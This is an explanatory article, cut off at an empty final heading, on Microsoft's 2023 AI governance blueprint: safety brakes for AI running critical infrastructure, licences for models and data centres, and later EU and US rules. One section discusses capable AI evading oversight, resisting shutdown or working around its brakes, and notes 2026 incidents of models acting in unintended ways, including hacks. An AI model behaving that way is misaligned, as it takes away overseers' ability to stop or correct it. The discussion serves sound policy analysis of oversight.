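# Microsoft's 2023 blueprint for governing AI and its safety brakes proposal

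## What Microsoft proposed in May 2023, and why then

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, subtitled *A Blueprint for the Future*, is a 42-page report on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. The company published it on 25 May 2023 with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith. Part 1 contains the blueprint's five proposals for public policy, and Part 2 describes Microsoft's internal rules. The most far-reaching proposals would require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, and licences for the most capable AI models and the data centres that run them. The report had no legal force. It combines advice to lawmakers with promises about Microsoft's own conduct, and readers can easily confuse the two because they appear side by side.

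Smith based the proposals on the claim that people must keep control of AI and that those who build and run it must answer to the law. Microsoft had adopted six ethical principles for AI in 2018, and he called accountability the bedrock for the others. He argued that nobody can hold designers and operators accountable unless the law governs their decisions and actions, so a company's good intentions cannot replace legislation. He cited social media as a warning. Technologists had praised it during the Arab Spring as a way to spread democracy, but about five years later it had become a weapon against democracy.

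### Microsoft's position in the spring of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI, an AI developer in San Francisco, released GPT-4, a foundation model. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data. People can use one for many tasks, from summarising a speech to writing computer code, without building a separate system for each.

Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI. It had invested in the company since 2019, and by 2023 it had provided billions of dollars in funding and cloud computing credits, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI*. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, which Microsoft had built west of Des Moines, Iowa, for OpenAI's exclusive use. In January 2023, OpenAI confirmed that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would remain the only cloud provider for all its work.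 Microsoft also sold business customers access to GPT-4 through Azure and used OpenAI's technology in its own products, including the Bing search engine.

Almost any rule for AI applications, models or data centres would therefore affect Microsoft. Smith acknowledged this in his launch speech, recorded as *Governing AI*, saying "we fit in at every layer." He added that start-ups would write applications too and that any company could build its own data centre. New rules would cost Microsoft money, but they could also help it by costing smaller rivals proportionately more, a worry that GeekWire raised the same day.

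Two events that month explain the timing. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. According to the White House (2023), they discussed the need for more openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate their safety, and protection against attackers. Officials also asked the companies to act consistently with two existing government documents, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the AI Risk Management Framework. Microsoft presented several of the promises in its report as a response to that meeting.

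On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed a new regulator that could license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the licence from a developer that broke the rules. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities that a model must pass before release, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. But Christina Montgomery of IBM told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, and she preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

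Nine days later, Microsoft endorsed both the licences and the new regulator that Altman had supported. Altman later changed his position, and by May 2025, Fortune reported, he was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

Smith presented the plan at Planet Word, a museum of language in Washington, to an audience that included members of Congress, officials, labour leaders and civil society groups. (One press report wrongly placed the speech at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, held the same week.) He had already shared the proposals with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who was working on his own framework. When Representative Ritchie Torres asked how Congress could slow AI down while keeping an advantage over China, Smith pointed to partnerships with other countries and urged Congress not to fall behind America's allies.

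### The five points

| Proposal | Who would have to act | New law? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build on government AI safety frameworks | The president and federal purchasing agencies; their suppliers | No: an executive order and purchasing rules |
| 2. Require safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure | Government, to define the systems; developers and operators, to build and test the brakes | Yes |
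| 3. Match legal duties to the layers of AI technology | Existing agencies and courts for applications; a new agency for highly capable models and their data centres | Mostly not for applications; yes for models and data centres |
| 4. Promote transparency and access for academics and non-profits | AI companies; Congress, to fund computing for researchers | Yes for labels on AI-made content; otherwise mainly funding and voluntary action |
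| 5. Form public-private partnerships | Governments, companies and non-profit organisations | None proposed |

Critical infrastructure, in point two, means systems whose failure would cause widespread harm, such as power grids, water supply and emergency services; the US government lists 16 sectors. A safety brake is a built-in way to detect unintended behaviour in an AI system and disengage or shut down the system. Point three contains the licensing scheme and a set of identity and labelling duties that Microsoft called KY3C, after the "know your customer" rule in banking. Points one, four and five are less well known but contain most of Microsoft's promises about its own conduct.

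### Point one: using the government's buying power

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within the US Department of Commerce, had issued its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had ordered the work in a 2020 law, and Microsoft was among the companies that took part. The framework is voluntary and gives organisations a method for handling AI risks under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage).

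To give the framework some force without waiting for Congress, Microsoft suggested an executive order under which federal agencies would buy AI for "critical decision systems" only from vendors that had attested to following the framework. Microsoft defined these as AI systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. Software that ranks applicants for a public benefit would fit this definition. Critical infrastructure is a separate category, so a program that balances load on a power grid belongs under point two.

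Under Microsoft's proposal, the White House budget office would tell agencies to buy such systems only from suppliers that had declared they met a minimum standard. A new office at NIST could set that standard, guide agencies and help train the officials who buy software. The government would also write optional model contract language, and agencies could be required to apply the framework to AI they developed themselves. Microsoft took the idea from cybersecurity, where federal suppliers already made such declarations.

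Self-attestation is a weak form of control because nobody checks the vendor's claim about itself before the sale. Much would have depended on the minimum standard, which Microsoft left for the new office to work out. The scheme also would not have directly bound a vendor that sold only to banks or hospitals. Its advantage was speed, and Smith also expected an indirect effect, saying in the speech that the order would "send a signal to the market".

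Microsoft's own promises under this point were more definite. It would implement the NIST framework over the summer so that all its AI services would benefit. Microsoft said its internal standard was already closely aligned with the framework, so the extra work was probably modest. It would also strengthen its red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find out how it fails. Before Microsoft deployed a high-risk system, qualified experts "independent of the product teams" would test it, an arrangement that Microsoft said it had borrowed from financial services. Those experts could be Microsoft employees from another department, so this was a weaker requirement than the outside audits Altman had described to the Senate.

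Microsoft also promised to measure faults specific to generative AI, such as how far a model's answer goes beyond the sources it was given. It promised to work with other developers on standards for highly capable models too, but set no date for doing so.

### Point four: transparency, and computing power for researchers

Microsoft conceded that openness and security can conflict. It noted that many experts think developers must keep a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model can do) secret, because anyone who obtains them can run the model. It therefore offered disclosures about how companies manage and use AI systems, not about the models' inner workings.

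Microsoft's one firm commitment to publish was an annual report on its policies, systems, progress and performance in managing AI responsibly. It proposed neither a required format nor an outside auditor, so it would choose what the report included. It also promised to keep designing its AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one and what its limits are.

Microsoft could support the public registry, but a government would have to create it. People would be able to look up a high-risk AI system and read, in non-technical language, where it was in use and what its operators had done to keep it safe and respect people's rights. The model was Amsterdam's Algorithm Register, which explains the city's own use of algorithms. Microsoft did not specify whether registration would be compulsory or whether private companies would have to list their systems alongside public bodies,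 and the registry's value depends largely on both.

By contrast, Microsoft favoured legal requirements to label AI-generated content "in important scenarios" and to give notice when someone had used AI to alter certain kinds of original material. It accepted that this would take new laws.

The rest of the point dealt with academic researchers' access to computing power. Training a large model had become so expensive that universities could not afford comparable work, and Microsoft observed that OpenAI had needed its investment in 2019 for much the same reason. Microsoft endorsed the National AI Research Resource, a proposed shared national facility that would give academics computing power, data, software and places to test systems. The 2020 law had started the planning, and a federal task force delivered its final report in January 2023. Microsoft offered to explore joining a pilot and suggested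 opening the resource to universities in allied countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom. In the speech, Smith acknowledged that one reason for including allies was to share the cost, since Congress would have to fund the resource and the United States was then a week from a possible default on its debt.

Microsoft also promised to spend more on its existing academic programmes so that outside researchers could use its foundation models and OpenAI's through Azure. They would use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to a model and receive its output. Researchers can learn a lot this way about how a model behaves, including whether it treats groups of people differently. However, they cannot inspect the model's weights, and the company under study controls their access. A publicly funded facility, the part of the proposal that Microsoft could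 not deliver alone, would give academics more independence, which is a fair argument for it. Microsoft also promised non-profit organisations free and low-cost AI tools.

### Point five: partnerships and marks of origin

The fifth point is the least specific. Microsoft wanted governments, companies and non-profit groups to work together, using AI to address problems that technology creates or worsens. It named protecting democracy, teaching AI skills and promoting environmental sustainability as areas for work, but set no budgets or deadlines.

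The blueprint cited two precedents. In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack online. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together governments and technology companies, which within two months had signed the Christchurch Call, a commitment to stop the spread of such footage. In Ukraine, the second precedent, technology companies helped to keep government services running and to repel Russian cyberattacks. Microsoft valued its own financial and technological assistance at $450 million. Both cases show companies and states acting quickly together, but the parties faced an emergency and largely agreed on what they wanted to stop, which is much less true of AI's effects on work or education.

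The concrete part concerned faked media. At Build that week, Microsoft announced a service that attaches digitally signed information about a file's origin when one of the company's tools generates an image or video. A viewer can then check that the file came from an AI system. The service uses a technical specification for recording where media came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded and whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Intel and Sony, maintains the specification. Microsoft said it would start with Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer.

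This kind of marking helps identify the output of participating companies. It does little against fakes made with tools that add no mark, because the absence of a mark proves nothing. Microsoft called the service "just a single" step, and proposed the legal duty to label under point four to cover everyone else.

### Part 2 and the later versions

Part 2 of the report describes how Microsoft governs its own AI work, through a Responsible AI Standard for engineers, an Office of Responsible AI, and special reviews of sensitive uses. Microsoft had completed about 600 of these reviews since 2019. Part 2 also includes a case study of the AI-assisted version of Bing and states that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full-time.

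Over the following months Microsoft adapted the blueprint for other governments. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith fitted the five points to the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation when he spoke in Brussels on 29 June 2023. He suggested that European public buyers could require certification of high-risk systems through third-party audits, a stricter test than the self-attestation he had proposed in Washington a month earlier. He also wanted a voluntary code among the G7 countries to include safety brakes and licensing, as a stopgap until formal regulation took effect.

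An Indian edition followed in August. Smith (2023) also published its foreword separately, in *India's AI Opportunity*. Microsoft's *Governing AI* for Japan came out that autumn. It kept the five headings, added Japanese case studies, and broadened the first point so that governments could base their purchasing rules on international standards as well as NIST's framework. *Governing AI* for the United Kingdom appeared around the government's AI safety summit in November. Smith's case for international rules changed little between editions. He wrote that common aviation standards mean no one has to refit an aircraft in mid-flight to New York, using a flight from Brussels, Delhi or Tokyo depending on the edition.

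## Safety brakes for AI that runs critical infrastructure

Microsoft's second point, safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure, was mainly a precaution for future systems. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, Smith (2023) conceded that relatively few AI systems yet had the kind of control that would call for a brake. He wanted Congress to start on the rules anyway because the technology was improving quickly.

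### The four steps

The government would begin by deciding which AI systems needed brakes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, already keeps the official list of critical sectors. A rule for every AI system in those sectors would cover far too much, since a power company also uses AI to draft emails and answer customers. Microsoft therefore proposed to regulate only AI that controls the operation of infrastructure, and suggested starting with systems that:

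- make decisions or take actions that affect large networks;
- handle physical inputs or outputs, for example by reading sensors or controlling machinery;
- act at least semi-autonomously, without a person approving every step; and
- could do serious physical, economic or environmental harm on a large scale.

A system would have to meet all four criteria. Microsoft also wanted the government to focus on highly capable AI, and Smith included that condition in the version he gave the Senate. The condition is questionable because a fairly simple program can black out a region if it controls enough power stations.

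Developers would then have to design brakes into the covered systems. Microsoft would let the form of the brake vary, but every system would have to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate" if it behaved in an unintended way. Disengaging could mean that an operator disconnects the AI from the machinery but leaves it running so engineers can examine the fault, while deactivating could mean shutting it down completely.

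Microsoft was inconsistent about who had to build the brakes. In the foreword, new laws would place the duty on operators, such as a power company, but in the body of the report it falls on developers. This matters because a company that buys an AI system may have no means of redesigning it. Smith resolved the inconsistency in his testimony, where developers would build the brakes and deployers (the organisations that put the system to use) would test them.

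The AI would have to be tested in the setting where it was going to work. A general model that had passed its developer's tests would need a fresh review before it ran a water system, and the operator would have to test each component as well as the whole. Smith wanted deployers to be accountable for proving that they could operate the brakes and that people remained in control "at all times". No operator could prove this with mathematical certainty for a system built on a large AI model, because engineers can test its behaviour in many situations but cannot work out in advance what it will do in all of them. A regulator would have to decide how much test evidence was enough.

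Finally, the AI could run only on computing infrastructure whose operator held a licence. The licence would require, among other things, a separate point at which people could intervene if the brake in the application failed. Microsoft noted that a utility could build its own infrastructure and qualify for a licence, so the rule would not force it to rent from a large cloud company.

### An illustration: one utility, two AI systems

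A hypothetical electricity company uses an AI system to balance its regional grid. Every few seconds, the AI raises or lowers the output of power stations and batteries so that supply matches demand. The company also has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their bills.

| Microsoft's criterion | AI that balances the grid | Customer service chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Affects large networks | Yes: a wrong order can affect the whole region | No: each conversation concerns one account |
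| Handles physical inputs or outputs | Yes: it reads sensors and directs power stations | No: it handles only text |
| Acts at least semi-autonomously | Yes: staff do not approve each order | Yes: staff do not approve each answer |
| Could cause large-scale harm | Yes: a blackout | No: a customer may get a wrong answer |
| **Needs a safety brake** | **Yes** | **No** |

Microsoft named customer service agents as an example of low-risk AI, but the exemption depends on what the company running the chatbot connects it to. If the chatbot could disconnect homes through their smart meters, a fault might cut off thousands of customers at once, and the chatbot would meet all four criteria.

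Suppose a software update corrupts the grid AI's data, so that demand appears to have fallen. The AI orders power stations to cut their output while homes and factories are using as much electricity as before. The frequency of the grid's alternating current, which drops when demand exceeds supply, begins to fall. The developer's safety brake, a monitoring program in the application, detects that the AI's orders are making the problem worse. It disconnects the AI from the power stations, switches to a conventional control program and alerts the control room.

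In a worse case, the monitoring program uses the same corrupted data and detects nothing. Staff see the frequency falling on their own instruments, but the update has also disabled the switch that would disconnect the AI. They call the data centre, where the operator blocks the AI's outgoing commands or stops the program. The licence would require this extra brake, but here it works only because the staff called. A data centre operator can see how much computing power a customer's program is using, but usually cannot judge whether an order to a power station makes sense.

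Microsoft expected utilities, data centre operators and regulators to coordinate closely, but did not explain how a data centre would learn of a fault or who could order it to act. The extra brake also creates a risk, because an attacker, or an employee who misread the situation, could use it to stop an AI that was working properly.

### Stopping an elevator and stopping a grid

Microsoft compared safety brakes for AI to the brakes on elevators. In the 1850s, the public thought Elisha Otis's elevators were too dangerous to use. At the New York World's Fair in 1854, he cut the cable holding his elevator above a crowd, and a brake caught it. Building codes later made such brakes compulsory. Microsoft also cited circuit breakers, emergency brakes on school buses and collision-avoidance systems on aircraft as precedents. This history is decent evidence that compulsory safety devices can make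 people willing to use a dangerous machine, but it is less helpful to an engineer who has to design a brake for a power grid.

An elevator is safe once it has stopped, even if its passengers are stuck, but a power grid has no equivalent safe state because something has to keep matching supply to demand. If a brake merely switched off the AI in the example, the power stations might hold their last settings while demand changed, and the brake could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. To keep the grid running safely, another controller has to take over, and it has to be ready before anything goes wrong. The company would have to maintain this fallback system, and its staff would have to practise running the grid without the AI. Aircraft are a better comparison than elevators, since a plane cannot stop in mid-air either, and its warning systems help the pilots keep flying it safely.

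Otis's brake also required no judgement, because it engaged when the cable lost tension. Somebody has to decide whether an AI's behaviour is unintended, and a strange order may be a fault or a good response to strange conditions. A brake that was too sensitive would repeatedly force the grid onto its fallback system, while one that was too tolerant might act after the damage was done. The control room, the developer and the data centre could easily disagree about whether an order was a fault. Microsoft wrote only that "the right people" should be able to use the brake quickly.

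How quickly a safety brake must act depends on the infrastructure. Trouble on a power grid can spread within seconds, so an automatic device would have to act first and people would take over afterwards. Staff at a reservoir might have hours to respond. A workable rule would probably need to specify, for each type of system, the maximum time for handing control to people and the state in which the brake must leave the system. Microsoft's report contains no technical standard for either.

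### Could a capable AI override its brakes?

Microsoft itself raised another objection, that AI more capable than people might work around the brakes, or predict how people would respond at every step and plan accordingly. Microsoft replied by citing tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude by experts from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The experts looked for dangerous abilities, such as evading human oversight and becoming hard to shut down, and concluded that neither model was capable enough to do those things.

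The objection was about future systems, but the tests covered two models that existed in early 2023. Microsoft partly accepted this limitation. It supported the Center's call for continuing research and argued that the uncertainty was a reason to regulate the most capable models directly. The brakes would therefore depend on a separate scheme to determine whether a model could defeat them.

Microsoft could also have cited its own proposal for a brake in the data centre, which does not need the AI's cooperation because no program, however capable, can send orders through a cut connection. But this helps only if people realise in time that they need to cut it, and an AI that could predict their responses might prevent that. The factual part of Microsoft's reply is now out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 in which their models acted in unintended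 ways, including several hacks, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026).

### The EU's rules on safety components

The nearest equivalent to Microsoft's proposal in binding law is probably the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act classifies an AI system as "high-risk", and applies stricter duties to it, if it is intended as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, explains that a failure could put lives at risk on a large scale and disrupt everyday social and economic activity.

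The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of "safety component". The term now means a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider (the company that supplies the system), is to prevent or reduce such risks. Systems intended only for automation, convenience or better performance do not fulfil a safety function.

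The supplier of the grid-balancing AI in the example might call it an automation tool, which would place it outside the first half of the definition. The second half could still cover it, because a failure could endanger people. Microsoft's criteria would be clearer here because they depend on what the system controls and how much harm it could do.

None of the draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is an AI that balances the electricity grid itself, so they do not settle whether such a system is high-risk. The Commission classes AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. It does not class AI that forecasts demand as high-risk, or AI that forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision, although it accepts that errors in the imbalance forecasts could affect grid stability.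 The closest example is perhaps a system that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights. The Commission treats that system as high-risk, and by the same reasoning an AI that balances the grid probably would be too.

Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission also lists a tool that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, which is not high-risk because it only informs the operator's decision. A utility could struggle to tell which description fits its own software. The examples are also not binding. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

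The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the high-risk category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet all of several conditions to qualify. But the category also includes systems that Microsoft's criteria would probably leave out. Under the draft examples, an AI pressure sensor in a water network and a translation tool that helps transport staff talk to drivers are both high-risk, although neither controls a network.

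The EU's AI Act has its own version of a brake for high-risk systems. Its human oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers the ability to override the AI's output and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". It also covers awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The reference to a safe state fills a gap in Microsoft's proposal, although the article does not define that state for a power grid. The article does not, however, require a licensed data centre or a separate brake in the computing infrastructure.

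These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which The National Law Review says include those used in critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the duties mainly because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Microsoft's proposal would probably have faced the same problem, because inspectors cannot check a brake until someone has specified what it must do.

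The amending law also clarifies an exemption for existing systems. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant deadline, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A power-grid AI system introduced in 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without the stop button described in Article 14.

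### American guidance and a Montana law

US federal agencies have relied on voluntary guidance in this area. In November 2024, for example, the Department of Homeland Security published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The department had consulted an advisory board whose members included Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Like the blueprint, the framework has separate recommendations for cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators. It encourages operators to monitor how their AI performs and to share the results with developers. It did not create a licence or make safety brakes compulsory.

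CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries issued more specific advice in December 2025, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and generators. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to plan for AI failures so that essential services can continue. This advice is closer to what a power grid needs than an elevator brake is, but operators are not required to follow it.

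Montana considered making a shutdown capability compulsory. Its Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, mainly limits the state government's power to restrict people's use of computing. The original bill would also have required anyone deploying AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. The final text omits that requirement. It instead requires deployers to have a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of the NIST framework or another recognised standard, which a company can do without building a shutdown capability.

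### The "emergency brake" of October 2026

Nadella returned to the subject on 10 October 2026, in a post on X about AI models that companies use in their own work. He wrote that an authorised person "should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task" (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He was concerned with advanced models in general, including AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He advised companies to treat a model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence, and to limit its access, record its actions and contain it from the start.

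Microsoft's 2023 proposal wanted a government to define a small class of dangerous systems and a regulator to oversee their brakes, whereas Nadella was recommending a practice to companies, for models that might have no connection with infrastructure. He also trusted the AI less. In the 2023 proposal, the system itself was supposed to detect unintended behaviour. Nadella wanted the controls outside the model so that it could not change or bypass them, according to 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *MS CEO "AI 언제든 멈출 수 있어야"⋯비상 장치 강조*. This answers the override objection better than the 2023 tests do, because it does not assume that the model is too weak to resist.

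A safe state is often easier to find for an office agent than for a power grid, because a half-written report can wait. An agent that is moving money or changing a database may still leave accounts or records in disorder if stopped midway. Nadella acknowledged that shutdown methods needed to improve as models became more capable, and called for common standards.

Smith's version was closer to the blueprint. In a BBC interview released on 11 October, he called for global rules that would include a brake for any AI controlling critical infrastructure or autonomous devices. *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft's Brad Smith tells the BBC* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the brake would sit both with the companies running the models and in the cloud. The 2023 criteria did not include autonomous devices, and adding them could bring in a single delivery robot whose failure would not cause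 a citywide blackout. Smith also wanted a legal duty to write incident reports and to tell victims when a rogue AI agent breaks into their systems. These duties would apply after an AI had done some harm, whereas in 2023 he had concentrated on stopping a dangerous AI in time.

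## Licences for models and data centres, and the case against them

In his launch speech, Smith called the third point the most substantive part of the blueprint. It bases regulation on how engineers build AI products. Microsoft described the technology as a stack of five parts, with data centres at the bottom and applications at the top, and proposed to regulate three of them: applications, models and data centre infrastructure. A company's legal duties would depend on which of these parts it controlled.

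For applications, Microsoft thought existing law was mostly enough. The law that bars a bank from discriminating by race or gender in mortgage decisions still applies when the bank uses AI to make them. Regulating applications is also practical because, in many cases, nobody can test for such harm until a company puts the model to a particular use. Agencies would need new staff more than new powers. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would need experts to judge the use of AI in drug trials.

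Microsoft wanted new law for highly capable models, its name for the few foundation models at or near the frontier of ability. Their developers would need a licence from a new agency. Microsoft argued that these models are hard to predict. As they grew, they had gained abilities that Microsoft had not foreseen and could not have observed in smaller versions, and it had sometimes discovered what a model could do only through a controlled release to users. This unpredictability is a good reason to examine a model before release, but it also makes it doubtful that the examination would find everything, since testers can miss an ability that nobody expects.

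### What the model licence would involve

A developer planning a large training run would notify the agency in advance and assess the model's risks, looking for dangerous or breakthrough abilities. Experts from inside and outside the company would then test the model extensively before release. This testing requirement is stricter than Microsoft's own promise under point one, which employees from another department could fulfil. Microsoft also wanted "multiple checkpoints along the way" but did not say when they would occur.

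The conditions of release would depend on the level of risk and on how well users, regulators and others could manage any remaining risk. For example, a developer might have to limit a model to certain uses. After release, the developer would monitor the model to check that the safeguards worked and that people remained in control. Smith added in the speech that the developer should tell the government about any problems.

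Microsoft set no pass mark for the tests and no deadline for the agency's decision, although Smith wanted licensing to move quickly enough not to slow innovation. It also left unclear whether a developer would need a licence before training a model. The report describes a licence to "develop or deploy" a model, which suggests that it might. Senator Jon Ossoff asked about this when Smith testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 12 September 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' transcript, Smith replied that it should mostly be "a license to deploy", with a duty to tell an independent authority when a training run began. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration certifying a new Boeing aircraft before an airline can fly it.

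The difference matters because a trained model is easy to copy. Microsoft called it "trivial" to move a model's weights across borders, and William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told the same hearing that even a very large model would fit on a USB drive. Under a licence to deploy, a company could train a dangerous model, and perhaps use it internally, after only notifying the authority. Thieves could steal the model before the authority had ruled on it.

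### Which models would need a licence

Microsoft considered two ways to separate highly capable models from the rest. One was to measure training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Compute is fairly easy to measure, but a better algorithm can produce the same ability with fewer calculations, so a fixed limit would miss a growing number of capable models over time. The other was to test for abilities that matter to safety and security. Microsoft thought this threshold would last longer but be more complex. It suggested starting with compute and moving to capabilities "in short order", but it didn't propose a compute limit or a list of capabilities.

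Capabilities are hard to define in a rule. The Stanford HAI policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warned officials not to expect everyone to apply a term such as "dangerous capabilities" in the same way without clear guidance. A capability test also cannot fully replace a compute limit, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The duty to give notice of a training run would still have to depend on compute, or on something else a developer knows in advance.

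Ossoff asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at the time or every model above a fixed level of ability. Smith said that GPT-4 could do perhaps 10,000 things well and was relatively easy to regulate because so few models like it existed. But an academic might use far fewer chips to build an open model that did only four things well, and somebody might use that model to create a dangerous virus. A compute threshold would probably not cover such a model, while a capability threshold could cover it only if somebody tested it. Testing every small model would burden the researchers whom Microsoft wanted to leave alone. Smith called this a conundrum and did not claim to have solved it.

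Dally preferred to judge a model's risk by its application. A model that decides on a medical procedure can do serious harm, he said, whereas one that controls a building's temperature can at worst waste some power or make people uncomfortable. This approach would be easier to apply, but it would not help with Smith's virus, because the academic would have released the model before anyone chose that use.

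### Licensed data centres and KY3C

Microsoft believed that an agency could not enforce the model licence effectively without also licensing the operators of data centres, much as governments license telecommunications networks. Highly capable models needed huge amounts of computing power and specialised chips, which these data centres provided.

To get a licence, an operator would have to meet technical standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture. It might also have to comply with export controls, which limit the technology that can go to certain countries. Once licensed, it would exchange threat information with the model's developer and the regulator, and provide the second brake for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Microsoft suggested that operators could also report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator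 could investigate.

Those reports would be useful only if developers had to train their models in licensed data centres, and Microsoft's blueprint is inconsistent about whether they would. In one passage, the licence applies to data centres used for "testing or deployment", while a chart refers to "training and deployment".

KY3C gathers several of these duties under one name. Banks must verify who their customers are, judge how risky they are and monitor transactions for signs of crime. Microsoft's version has three parts:

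- *Know your cloud.* The developer of a highly capable model would have to use licensed data centres.
- *Know your customer.* In sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with a customer would have to know who that customer was. This could be the developer, the application provider or the data centre operator.
- *Know your content.* A label or other mark would tell people when AI had produced or altered a video, an image or a recording.

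The labelling duty has little in common with the banking rule, since it informs the audience rather than helping a company know its customers. The customer checks are closer to what banks do, but Microsoft left open who should collect and keep the data when several companies stand between a model and its user. In his written testimony, Smith accepted that lawmakers would have to balance fighting crime against privacy and freedom of expression.

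### One model, from training to a mortgage decision

Suppose a start-up trains a highly capable model in a rented data centre and sells access to it through an API. A bank uses the model to help assess mortgage applications. The table assumes that the data centre licence covers training.

| Stage | Start-up | Data centre operator | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notifies the agency in advance | Needs a data centre licence; may have to report the training run | No role yet |
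| Testing | Assesses risks; brings in outside experts | Protects the model against theft | No role yet |
| Release | Needs a model licence | Needs a data centre licence to host the model | No role yet |
| Sale of access | Checks who the bank is, if the use is sensitive | May share this duty | Identifies itself |
| Mortgage decisions | Monitors the model and reports problems | Maintains security | Needs no AI licence; must obey lending law |

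The bank's decisions affect the applicants most directly, but the bank needs no new permission. If the model led it to reject people because of their race, it could not use the start-up's licence as a defence. The licensing tests would reveal little about how the model handles mortgages, because they would mainly check for dangerous abilities. If the start-up built its own data centre instead of renting one, it would need both licences.

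### How Washington and Google responded

At the launch, Representative Ritchie Torres had worried about losing ground to China. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, took up licensing and worried more about repeating the mistakes Congress had made with social media. In September 2023 they released a framework for a US AI law, which was only an outline and had no legal force.

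The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would make companies register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

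The framework resembled the blueprint but was broader. It covered facial recognition systems regardless of how little computing power they needed, and it would let people sue AI companies for harm. It did not include a licence for data centres. It also used the phrase "safety brakes" differently, to include telling people when AI was making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review.

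In supporting the framework, Smith went further than he had in May. He told the subcommittee that a licence was "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios, including the riskiest applications and the most advanced models. Hawley then asked why parents should trust Microsoft with children as young as 13 who used its Bing chatbot. Smith replied that he was not asking for trust, and "that's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet and urged him to raise the age limit now, but Smith would not commit to doing so.

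Others in Washington were divided. Senator John Kennedy thought Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and would probably take "baby steps". The executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June that the country might need a new body to license AI software. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* supported licensing but recommended that the law itself set specific thresholds, which the oversight body could adjust over time.

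Google had taken a different position in a white paper published the week before the blueprint. Jeremy Kahn (2023) reported in *Microsoft*, a news article for Fortune, that Google stopped short of calling for a new agency. It wanted existing regulators to update their rules for AI and report regularly on gaps in the law, which could have led to a new regulator later. Microsoft quoted Google's recommendation with approval, but only for applications. In the example, the companies therefore agreed about the bank but not the start-up.

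### Objections to any licensing scheme

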